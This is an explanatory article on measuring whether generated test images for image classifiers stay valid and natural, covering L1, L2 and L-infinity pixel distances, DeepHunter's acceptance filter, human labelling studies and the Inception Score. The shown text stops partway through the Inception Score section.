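# Judging whether synthesized test images for classifiers are realistic: L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

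## Test images made for classifiers, and what can be wrong with them

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a set of animals. Developers usually measure its accuracy on labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and labelling more of them is slow. Software engineering researchers have therefore built test input generators, which are tools that make new images to find ones that a trained classifier gets wrong.

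A tester learns something from a wrong answer only if the new image is still a fair example of the task. Asking people about every image is expensive, so papers on these tools often report computed numbers instead. Some measure how much the pixels differ from those of an original image. Two others, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, come from research on programs that generate pictures.

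### What a classifier returns

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. Researchers try out many of these tools on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 255. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, often take 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, about 150,000.

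Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, describe a classifier as a function from arrays of one fixed shape to lists of probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. The network first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

If the raw scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and testers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

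This calculation produces a highest-scoring class even if the array shows nothing recognizable, because exponentials are always positive and the division makes them sum to one. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts this with conventional software. A square-root function can check its input and raise an error if the number is negative, whereas a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car.

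The classifier's confidence can also be high in such cases. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that people could not recognise, some of them plain static, which networks of that time classified with 99.99% confidence.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, so there are 256 to the power 784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. Almost all of them look like static. A tool that searched only for images that the classifier gets wrong, with nothing to keep it near real digits, would be unlikely to find one that looks like a digit.

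### Three ways of making a test image

Most generators therefore begin from a seed: a real, labelled image that the classifier gets right.

The most direct approach is to change the seed's pixels. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an early tool that brightens or darkens the whole picture or covers part of it with a small patch. The tool looks for changes that also raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that a set of tests activates above a chosen threshold. Other pixel tools add faint noise across the image. Images made in these ways stay close to their seeds, which helps keep them recognisable but limits the tester to images much like those they already had. Riccio and Tonella consider such images more relevant to security testing than to testing ordinary use, because cameras seldom produce these corruptions unless they malfunction.

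Other tools work through a generative model, a network that has learned to produce pictures resembling its training set. The model turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The space of all such vectors is its latent space, and moving a short way through it can change the slant of a digit or the pose of an animal. A generator can thus search among latent vectors and leave the pixels to the model. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, set out one such search:

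1. Take a latent vector whose image the classifier labels correctly.
2. Make 25 copies and add a little random noise to each.
3. Turn each copy into an image and run the classifier on it.
4. For each image, subtract the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the expected class.
5. Keep the vectors with the lowest results, combine and perturb them to refill the population, and go back to step 3.

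The search stops when the difference in step 4 falls below zero, which means the predicted label has changed, or after 250 rounds. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) instead add small numbers to the outputs of the generative model's early layers, which control high-level features of the object.

What counts as the seed depends on the type of model. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that converts a real image into a latent vector, so the seed is a real image. With the two other common types, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, Maryam and colleagues draw a random latent vector and specify the class by a label or a text prompt. The first image generated serves as the seed, so the seed is itself synthetic. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues,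 2026) describes a tool that also starts from random noise. It then adjusts a small network attached to a diffusion model until the image causes the error the tester asked for. In such cases there is no real original to compare with the test image, although a distance measure could still compare the final image with the first one.

The remaining approach changes a model of the object. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that traces an MNIST digit and stores it as a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve is a smooth line whose shape depends on a start point, an end point and two control points. DeepJanus shifts these points slightly and redraws the digit as 28 by 28 pixels. Because the tool only moves curves, small shifts give smooth strokes on a clean background, much like handwriting. This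 approach requires a suitable model of the object. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) compares its own tool with DeepJanus on digits and clothing but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because it found no suitable model for such detailed photographs.

### The missing label

However a tool makes an image, nobody has labelled it. Testers need an independent source of the right answer to know that a program's answer is wrong, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem. In Dunn and colleagues' formal version, $O(x)$ is the correct label of image $x$, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier predicts, and the test fails when $f(x) \neq O(x)$. The tester can compute $f$ for any image but can get $O$ only by asking people, because if a program for $O$ existed, there would have been no reason to train $f$.

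Testers usually get round this by assuming that $O(x+p) = O(x)$ for a seed $x$ with a known label and any pixel change $p$ whose size is within a small limit $\varepsilon$. A failure is then any case where $f(x+p) \neq O(x)$, which the tester can check because the label of $x$ is known. Latent-space tools rest on the same idea, but they limit the movement in the generative model's latent space. When the seed is itself synthetic, its expected label is the class that the tester requested, which further assumes that the model generated an image of that class.

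*DeepXplore* avoids the need for a label by running several networks built for the same task on one image and checking whether they disagree. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, but, as *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out, the disagreement does not show which. It also does not show whether the image had a right answer at all.

The small-change assumption is convenient, and it is hard to dispute for very small pixel changes. It becomes less reliable as the limit on pixel changes grows, and even less reliable in latent space, where a small step can change a large part of the image.

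### Validity, label preservation and naturalness

An image can go wrong in ways that are easy to run together.

Riccio and Tonella (2022) define an image as *valid* if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from the task's set of classes. A photograph of a car, however good, is not valid for an animal classifier.

*Label preservation* means that a person gives the test image the same label as its seed. It requires validity, because a person who cannot label the image at all has not given it the seed's label.

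*Naturalness*, also called realism, is how closely a test image resembles the real images of the task. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, want natural images so that test cases reflect realistic scenarios.

Riccio and Tonella illustrate the difference between these ideas with a digitally altered photograph of a dog. People can still see an animal, so the image is valid, and if they call it a dog, it has also kept its label. But it may look unlike any real photograph. An image can also lose its label while still looking natural, as when a tool gradually opens the loop at the top of a handwritten 9 until people read it as a 4. The result is valid and may be as natural as any 4 in MNIST, but it no longer matches its original label. A perfect measure of naturalness would still give it the highest score.

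Some images are borderline cases. Riccio and Tonella's DeepJanus paper shows a distorted 5 whose upper part has closed into a circle, so a reader might also take it for a 9. People would probably differ on whether they could "confidently" label it.

Papers use these words differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) asked its annotators only "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A "no" could mean that the image is an unreadable smudge or a clear digit of another class, so the question merges validity with label preservation. *CNS-Bench* (2025) asked annotators whether the object belongs to its class and told them not to judge whether the picture looks realistic. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) calls a pair of images valid when the changed image is a legitimate modification of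 the original. The same image could therefore be valid under one of these definitions and invalid under another.

### What bad images do to a count of failures

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and on 200 of them the predicted label differs from the seed's label. The tool reports 200 failures. When people look at those 200 images, they can't recognize anything in 50. Another 60 now show a different class, and people give them the same label the classifier did, so the classifier was right and the expected label was wrong. That leaves 90 real mistakes, less than half the reported number.

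A rival tool, also making 1,000 images, reports only 120 failures. Among these, 10 are unreadable and 10 are correct answers to images that changed class, which leaves 100. By the raw count the first tool wins by 200 to 120. By real mistakes it loses, 90 to 100. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any pair of tools that differ in how often they spoil their images.)

Lost labels also hide failures. If every human reader now sees the 9 as a 4 and the classifier still returns 9, the classifier is wrong, but the tool records a success because the prediction matches the seed's label.

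Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues complain in *DEEPNAQQAL* that failures on invalid images inflate the metrics and give testers little they can act on. They also note that checking images by hand is costly and does not scale. Some papers pay people to look at samples of the images, but it is tempting to rely instead on a number that a computer can produce in seconds.

### Measures for one image and measures for a whole set

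*Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) divides the available metrics into single-image metrics, which compare one generated image with one reference image, and distribution-level metrics, which score a whole collection at once. Both kinds are still used, for example in *Cam2Sim* (2026), which tries to make simulated driving scenes look like camera footage. Four measures matter most for images used to test classifiers.

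| Measure | What the tester supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L-infinity distance | a test image and its seed | a number for that image, from the pixel changes |
| LPIPS, a learned distance | a test image and its seed | a number for that image, from the internal features of a neural network |
| Inception Score | the test suite alone | a number for the suite |
| Fréchet Inception Distance | the test suite and a reference set of real images | a number for the suite |

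The test suite is the set of test images that the tester scores together. A per-image measure can identify an image that has changed too much from its seed, and it is easy to average over the suite. But it requires a seed and measures only the change from it, so it doesn't detect a poor seed. A per-set measure needs no seeds, so it suits images that began as random noise. However, it gives one score for the whole set, so the tester can't use it to find which images to discard, such as one smudge among 99 good digits.

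Both per-set scores depend on a second classifier, the Inception network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the design, and *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) revised it. The revised network takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. Successive layers shrink it to an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and a pooling step condenses the grid into one list of 2,048 numbers, the image's features. A final layer converts the features into 1,000 raw scores, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

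As *A-BDD* (2024) notes, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance both use a pretrained version of this network, Inception-v3. The Inception Score uses the 1,000 probabilities, and the Fréchet Inception Distance uses the 2,048 features. Testers normally don't retrain the network for their own task.

A paper that scores handwritten digits with the Inception network uses two classifiers, the one under test and Inception itself, which was trained on photographs from ImageNet. The tester has to enlarge each digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 299 by 299 and copy its single grey channel into three. ImageNet has classes for pizza and teddy bears but none for a handwritten 9, so Inception still returns probabilities for its 1,000 classes when given a 9, though none of them is correct.

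## Measuring the change to an image: L1, L2 and L-infinity distances

When a tool makes a test image by altering a seed image, the simplest check is to measure how much the pixel values changed. Subtracting the seed from the test image, value by value, gives a list of differences, which a pixel distance condenses into one number. If that number is small, testers usually assume that the seed's label still applies to the test image.

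### The formulas

Let $x$ be the seed, $x'$ the test image and $n$ the number of values in each, and let $d_i = x'_i - x_i$ be the change in value $i$. The three common distances are:

$$L_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i| \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2} \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |d_i|$$

L1 penalises the total change, no matter how the tool spreads it. Changing ten values by 0.1 each gives an L1 of 1, and so does changing one value by 1.

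L2 penalises concentrated change more heavily because it squares each difference before adding. The ten small changes now give 0.32, while the single large one still gives 1.

L-infinity measures only the largest change to any single value. Once a tool has changed one value by 0.1, it can change every other value by 0.1 without increasing the distance.

All three belong to one family, the $L_p$ distances or "p-norms". *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general formula:

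$$L_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the L1 distance, and setting it to 2 gives L2. As $p$ grows, the largest difference increasingly dominates the sum, and the distance approaches L-infinity.

Papers also use L0, which *IWA* (2021) defines as the number of positions where the two images differ. It ignores the size of each change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes L0 as the number of altered pixels, but other papers count each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so one recoloured pixel can count as 1 or as 3.

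### Two changes to the same image

A CIFAR-10 colour image has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 values, which can be scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Suppose one tool raises every value in such an image by 8/255, or about 0.031, without pushing any above 1. Another tool turns a single black pixel white, which changes three values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
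|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

For the brightened image, L1 is 3,072 × 0.0314 and L2 is 0.0314 × √3,072. For the white dot, L1 is 1 + 1 + 1 and L2 is √3.

The two changes have practically equal L2 distances, but the brightening has 32 times the L1 distance of the dot and 1/32 of its L-infinity distance. A tester who rejects every image with an L-infinity distance above 0.05 would therefore keep the brightened image and discard the one with the dot. Rejecting every image with an L1 distance above 10 would do the reverse, although people could probably still recognise the truck in both images.

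### Why the numbers do not carry over between papers

A distance is hard to interpret without the pixel scale. If the same image has pixel values from 0 to 255, the brightening gives an L1 distance of 24,576, an L2 distance of 443 and an L-infinity distance of 8.

L1 and L2 also grow with the size of the image. Raising every value by 8/255 in a 28 by 28 greyscale digit gives an L1 of 24.6 and an L2 of 0.88. The same change to a 224 by 224 colour photograph gives an L1 of 4,722 and an L2 of 12.2. L-infinity is 0.031 in both cases.

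Some papers might report L1 divided by the number of values, which turns the 96.4 above into 0.031 and the 3 into 0.001. A paper may also average distances over the test suite, which can hide badly damaged images. For example, if 99 images have an L2 of 1 and one has an L2 of 30, the average is 1.29.

A limit on one distance does imply a limit on another, though often a loose one. Suppose no value may change by more than $e$. Each squared difference is then at most $e^2$, so the sum of all $n$ squares is at most $ne^2$, and

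$$L_2 \le e\sqrt{n}.$$

The two sides are equal when every value changes by exactly $e$, as in the brightening example. By the same reasoning, L1 can reach $ne$. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image but 12.2 on a 224 by 224 photograph, seven times as much. Goodfellow notes in the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that an L-infinity limit permits relatively large changes by the other measures.

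An L2 limit of 1 or more does not restrict any single value, since no value can change by more than 1. An L2 distance of 6 is enough to turn 12 pixels from black to white, because that changes 36 values by 1 and √36 is 6.

### How testing tools use a distance

Some tools treat the distance as a hard limit. A well-known example is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that security researchers designed to fool classifiers and that testers have since borrowed. With $h$ for the classifier, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the change, it looks for

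$$\max_{\delta} \; \text{loss}\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert \delta \rVert_p$ is the $L_p$ distance and the loss is a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The tool works out in which direction to nudge each value to raise the loss, takes a small step, and pulls the image back if it has left the permitted region. For L-infinity this last part is easy: any value that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ goes back to exactly $\varepsilon$ from the seed. Researchers call the permitted region a norm ball.

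Other tools minimise the distance and set no fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, as Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, present it, searches for the change that makes

$$\alpha \cdot \text{loss}\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lVert \delta \rVert_p$$

as small as possible. The loss here is one that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and $\alpha$ sets how much a wrong answer is worth compared with a small change. Each seed ends up with its own distance, so a suite made this way has no common limit unless the tester adds one.

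A paper can also report a distance as a score for the images it has generated. Lower is usually considered better, because the images have stayed closer to their seeds. *DeepXplore* instead uses the average L1 distance between generated images and their seeds as a measure of diversity, so higher is better. It ran its tool on 2,000 MNIST seeds, with and without the part of its objective that rewards neuron coverage, and counted a higher average in favour of using coverage.

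Distance from the seed is a poor measure of variety, although a tool that barely alters its seeds does give the tester little that is new. If a tool brightens every seed by the same large amount, the average L1 distance is high even though the tool has made only one kind of change. If it replaces every seed with static, the average is higher still. Readers can't tell whether an "increased L1 distance" is an improvement without knowing what the distance was meant to measure.

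Finally, a distance can serve as an acceptance filter, where a tool changes images more or less freely and then discards those too far from the originals.

### DeepHunter's filter

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that repeatedly mutates images at random and keeps those that drive the network into new internal states. Its mutations either change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) or move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). After several rounds an image may no longer show anything recognizable, so the tool checks each new image with a rule based on L0 and L-infinity.

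Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, adopted the rule for their own experiments. In their version, a mutated image is acceptable if either of these holds:

- the number of changed pixels is less than $\alpha$ times the number of pixels in the image;
- the largest change to any value is less than $\beta$ × 255.

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.4. Xie and colleagues explain that if very few pixels have changed, the image has presumably kept its meaning and those pixels may take any value, but if many have changed, each may change only by a limited amount.

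Those settings allow large changes. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, and 20% of that is 204.8, so an image still passes if a 14 by 14 patch, which covers 196 pixels, is replaced with any content. The patch could hide an animal's head or replace it with another animal's.

The second condition allows every value in the image to change by up to 101 grey levels out of 255. Black can rise to 101 while white falls to 154, which leaves about a fifth of the original contrast. On the 0 to 1 scale, the first condition allows an L2 distance of up to 24.7 (204 pixels, or 612 values, each changed by 1), and the second allows up to 22.0. The largest possible L2 distance for an image of this size is 55.4.

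The rule requires only one of the two conditions. If it required both, the patch would still be allowed, but its values could change by at most 101 levels.

Xie and colleagues add two safeguards. DeepHunter shifts or rotates each image only once, because repeated shifts and rotations are more likely to ruin it. It then measures pixel changes against a reference image that has undergone the same shift or rotation, so that the pixels still correspond. The rule therefore never tests the shift or rotation itself, which Xie and colleagues assume does no harm with cautious settings. They also use an L1 distance to plan the search. DeepHunter adds up how much an image has already changed from its reference, subtracts this from a maximum, and gives more attempts to images with a larger remainder.

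The published pseudocode of Yuan and colleagues compares each new image with the image it was directly made from, and accepted images go back into the pool for further mutation. If their program follows the pseudocode literally, an image could move by 100 grey levels in one round and another 100 in the next, and pass the check both times. Yuan and colleagues also switched the check off for their purely random mutation baseline, so that baseline could include images that the check would have removed from the other runs.

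### Harmless changes with large distances

When a one-pixel-wide white vertical line on a black 32 by 32 image moves one pixel to the right, 32 pixels turn black and 32 turn white. Each pixel has three color values, so 192 values change by the full range. The L1 distance is 192, L2 is 13.9 and L-infinity is 1. Almost nobody would notice the move, but its L2 distance is eight times that of the white dot or the slight brightening.

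The same thing happens with photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-sized pictures, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated to fool a classifier. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed from the original, L2 was at least 15.83 and L-infinity was at least 0.87. Both pictures would fail the plain version of DeepHunter's rule, while a picture of the same dog with a black square over its face would pass. The shifted or rotated pictures would fail because nearly every pixel has changed and some values have changed by far more than 40% of the range.

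A change in lighting has a similar effect. If a passing cloud lowers every value in a small colour photograph by 0.2, the L2 distance is 11.1 and the L1 distance is 614. DeepHunter's exemption doesn't cover this case, although a drop of 0.2 is within the 0.4 limit.

The underlying problem is that the formulas ignore pixel positions. Shuffling the pixels of the seed and the test image in the same way would turn both into meaningless speckle but leave every one of these distances unchanged. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also criticizes the distances for treating all pixels alike, when people depend more on some of them, such as those that form edges.

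### Small distances that change the label

For testing, it is worse for the filter to accept an image that no longer matches its label than to reject a harmless one, because the first error makes the count of failures wrong, while the second only loses the tester one test.

Real digits of different classes can be close together in L1 distance. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow searched MNIST for close pairs from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair had an L1 distance of 19.9. Brightening a whole digit image by 7 grey levels out of 255, which few people would notice, produces a copy that is further from the original, at an L1 distance of 21.5.

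Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 participants in the United States and ran a separate study for each of L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant saw 25 images, chose the best of ten labels for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw original images. A second saw images that an attack had altered to fool a classifier while trying to keep the change hard to see. The third saw images altered to mislead people as well, at a distance from the originals similar or identical to the second group's.

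For L0, the researchers used 75 MNIST digits. The ordinary attack succeeded on 68 and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. A team member then edited all 75 by hand in a photo editor, changing 4.5% on average. For L2 and L-infinity, they used 100 CIFAR-10 images per measure, with distances of 6 and 0.1 respectively for pixel values between 0 and 1. To make the misleading versions, they steered the attack towards a low structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images.

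| Share of answers that matched the original label | Original images | Altered to fool the classifier only | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, the distances in the last two columns are about the same, but what people read in the images is very different.

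The confidence ratings suggest that the changes damaged the images in two ways. People who saw the hand-edited digits gave an average confidence rating of 4.19, nearly as high as those who saw the originals. They were reading a different digit, so most of these images were still valid but no longer matched their original label. For the misleading photographs, the average fell to about 3. Participants had to pick one of the ten classes even if they recognised nothing, so some of those answers were probably guesses about images that were no longer valid.

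In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched systematically for label changes. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the closest one, and altered the test digit towards that one. The L0 version copied only some of the clusters of differing pixels, to keep the number of changed pixels low. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

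| Limit on the change | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 26 pixels on average for successful changes | 55% | – |
| L-infinity of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The untouched digits caused no such trouble: all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

Twenty-six pixels are 3.3% of an MNIST image. DeepHunter's filter with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 would allow changes to 156 pixels, so typical label-changing digits from the L0 experiment would easily pass. The digits made with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 would also pass.

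In one part of this experiment, Tramèr and colleagues measured how such images affect a test result. They used a classifier whose answer is proven to stay correct for 87% of the MNIST test images as long as no value changes by more than 0.4. In that proof, "correct" means matching the seed's label. The classifier gave the seed's label for 96% of the 100 images that the program had made at that limit, but its answer matched people's labels on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it assumes that changes within the limit don't alter the true label, and in many of these images they did.

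Retraining a classifier on its failures, each labelled with the seed's class, can make this worse. Among the digits with L0 changes that people had assigned to a new class, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80%, and a network built to resist L0 changes agreed on only 38%. The more robust networks had learned to ignore changes that altered the class people saw.

These images are small and simple, and the effect is easiest to produce on MNIST. For larger photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples but report no human study. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, at an L2 distance of 19, and showed that random noise with the same L2 was practically invisible. They also cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering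 a small object takes few pixels.

### When people notice a change

A change can be visible even when it is far too small to alter the label. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied the point at which changes become visible. Of the 32 attack papers they had surveyed, 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth relied on the unsupported assumption that the norms match human perception.

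Their participants started from a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, including scattered dots, rectangles of different sizes and the noise from two standard attacks. They kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

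If people judged by some fixed norm, all the just-noticeable versions of one photograph would have the same distance from it. They didn't, by a wide margin. For the panda, the median L1 was 1,068,581 for noise from one attack and 8,928 for 96 coloured dots, a ratio of about 120. For the macaw, the median L2 was 1,049 for noise from the other attack and 4,402 for a shift in every value. For the cat, the median L-infinity was 35 for a small rectangle and 12 for a large one. (All of these are on the 0 to 255 scale.)

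That rules out three norms. To rule out the whole family, Sen and colleagues compared two changes that have equal distances under any $p$. Both altered the red value of 288 pixels by the same step $a$, giving a distance of $a \times 288^{1/p}$. In one, the pixels were scattered across the cat picture, and in the other they were around the cat's eyes. People noticed the scattered change at a median step of 62 and the change around the eyes at 37. No choice of $p$ can account for that difference, because the distance doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are.

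The rarely used 3-norm came closest to matching people's judgements, though it still varied a good deal. SSIM and the distance between Inception network features did not match them either. Sharif and colleagues had similar doubts about SSIM, which was only 0.36 (where 1 means identical) for the slightly transformed horse but 0.89 for two pictures of different animals. Learned distances such as LPIPS are another attempt to match people's judgements.

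This study used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original at any time, which a person labelling test images normally can't do. It also sets a stricter standard than a tester needs, because a test image may look altered and still be a good picture of a cat. The two labelling studies are better evidence for deciding whether an altered image keeps its label.

The scale problem also affects comparisons between these studies. The macaw image changed less per value than the small photographs used by Sharif and colleagues, even though its L2 was 1,049 and theirs was 6. Dividing each L2 by the square root of the number of values, and putting both on the 0 to 255 scale, gives a typical change of about 2 grey levels per value for the macaw and about 28 for the small photographs.

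### The case for a norm limit

Goodfellow notes that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Computing one takes a subtraction per value and a sum, with no need for a second neural network, a reference set or paid annotators. Two laboratories that use the same scale and the same images will get the same number. A hard limit also applies to every image in the suite, whereas a good average can hide individual failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose norm-limited attacks for their study (with L-infinity limits of 0.1 to 0.3 for PGD) because they found these methods efficient and able to produce natural examples.

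The human results partly support them. Sharif and colleagues stress that their findings do not show that the images in earlier papers were visibly altered. In their middle group, where the attack wasn't designed to mislead people, answers for the L0 and L2 images stayed close to those for the originals. The drop from 91% to 79% for L-infinity is harder to dismiss, particularly since the researchers had added a step to keep those images similar to the originals.

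An ideal distance is out of reach, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a distance would agree perfectly with human labels, so every image with the same label as $x$ would be closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. A programmer could then store one labelled example per class and give each new image the label of its nearest example, and that label would always be right.

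A tester can still avoid changing labels by setting a low enough limit on the distance. Each seed has some smallest change that would give it a different label. If the limit is below the smallest such change for all the seeds, every test image that people can still label would keep its seed's label. However, this limit would also exclude most harmless changes, including the one-pixel shift. Sharif and colleagues add that a tighter limit may leave a tool unable to find any failures.

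A generous limit can also admit images that have changed class, so that the tool records a classifier's correct answers as failures. A search that rewards failures will then tend to collect these images, and the better the classifier is, the larger their share of the reported failures is likely to be. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 on photographs makes this unlikely. A limit of 0.3 or 0.4 makes it much more likely, and at that level I would not trust a failure count until people had labelled a sample of the images.

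### Images without a seed

These distances require an original image for comparison, and images generated from random noise have none. A tester could instead measure the distance to the nearest real image in the training set. But a good new drawing of a 7 may sit a pixel to the left of every 7 in the set, and the distance would then be large for the same reason as with the shifted line. In a latent-space search, it is easier to measure the distance between the first and last images, but if the first is a smudge, a small distance means that the last is a smudge too.

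## The Inception Score

Unlike a pixel distance, the Inception Score does not require an original image. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one that makes pictures and one that tries to tell them from real ones.

GAN training doesn't produce a number for comparing one GAN with another. Salimans and colleagues paid people online to sort real pictures from generated ones, but the results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting generated pictures, so the same GAN looked worse. The researchers wanted an automatic score that would agree with human judgments.

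The score is higher when a classifier can confidently name what is in each picture and the set as a whole contains many different things. Testers later adopted the score for test suites, where they usually treat a higher value as a sign of naturalness.

### How to compute the score

1. Run the Inception network on every image and record its probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
2. Average these lists over the whole set, class by class.
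3. For each image, compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its own list from the average list. This is a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another.
4. Take the mean of these divergences.
5. Raise $e$ to the power of that mean.

Let $p(x_i)$ be the list for image $i$, $\bar p$ the average list and $N$ the number of images. Then

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad \text{IS} = \exp\left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, \bar p\big) \right)$$

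The divergence is zero when an image's class probabilities equal the average over the set. It is large when the network assigns most of the probability to a class that is rare in the rest of the set.

Salimans and colleagues say the exponential in the last step only makes the values easier to compare. Barratt and Sharma (2018) suggest dropping it in *A Note on the Inception Score*. Without it, the score directly measures how much seeing an image reduces the uncertainty about its ImageNet class.

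Salimans and colleagues advise using a large set, such as 50,000 images, because the score partly measures variety. Researchers often score ten groups of 5,000 images and average the results, as Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) did in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Test suites are often far smaller, which makes the score less reliable.

### A two-class example

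Suppose the network knows only cats and dogs, and a suite has four images. The network gives two of them the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other two (0.1, 0.9). The average list is (0.5, 0.5). For the first image, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

By symmetry the other three images have the same divergence, so the mean is also 0.368, and the score is $e^{0.368}$, or about 1.44.

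If all four images are cats with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), each is as recognisable as before. But the average list is now also (0.9, 0.1), so every divergence is zero and the score is $e^0 = 1$, the lowest possible value.

| The four images | Average list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| two clear cats, two clear dogs (0.9 for the right class) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.44 |
| three clear cats, one clear dog | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.33 |
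| two less clear cats, two less clear dogs (0.8 for the right class) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.21 |
| four clear cats | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 |
| four smudges, each at (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Four clear images of cats get the same Inception Score as four smudges, and a lower score than a mixture of less clear cats and dogs. A tester therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the images are poor or the suite lacks variety.

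### The lowest and highest possible values

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so the mean is at least 0 and the score is at least 1.

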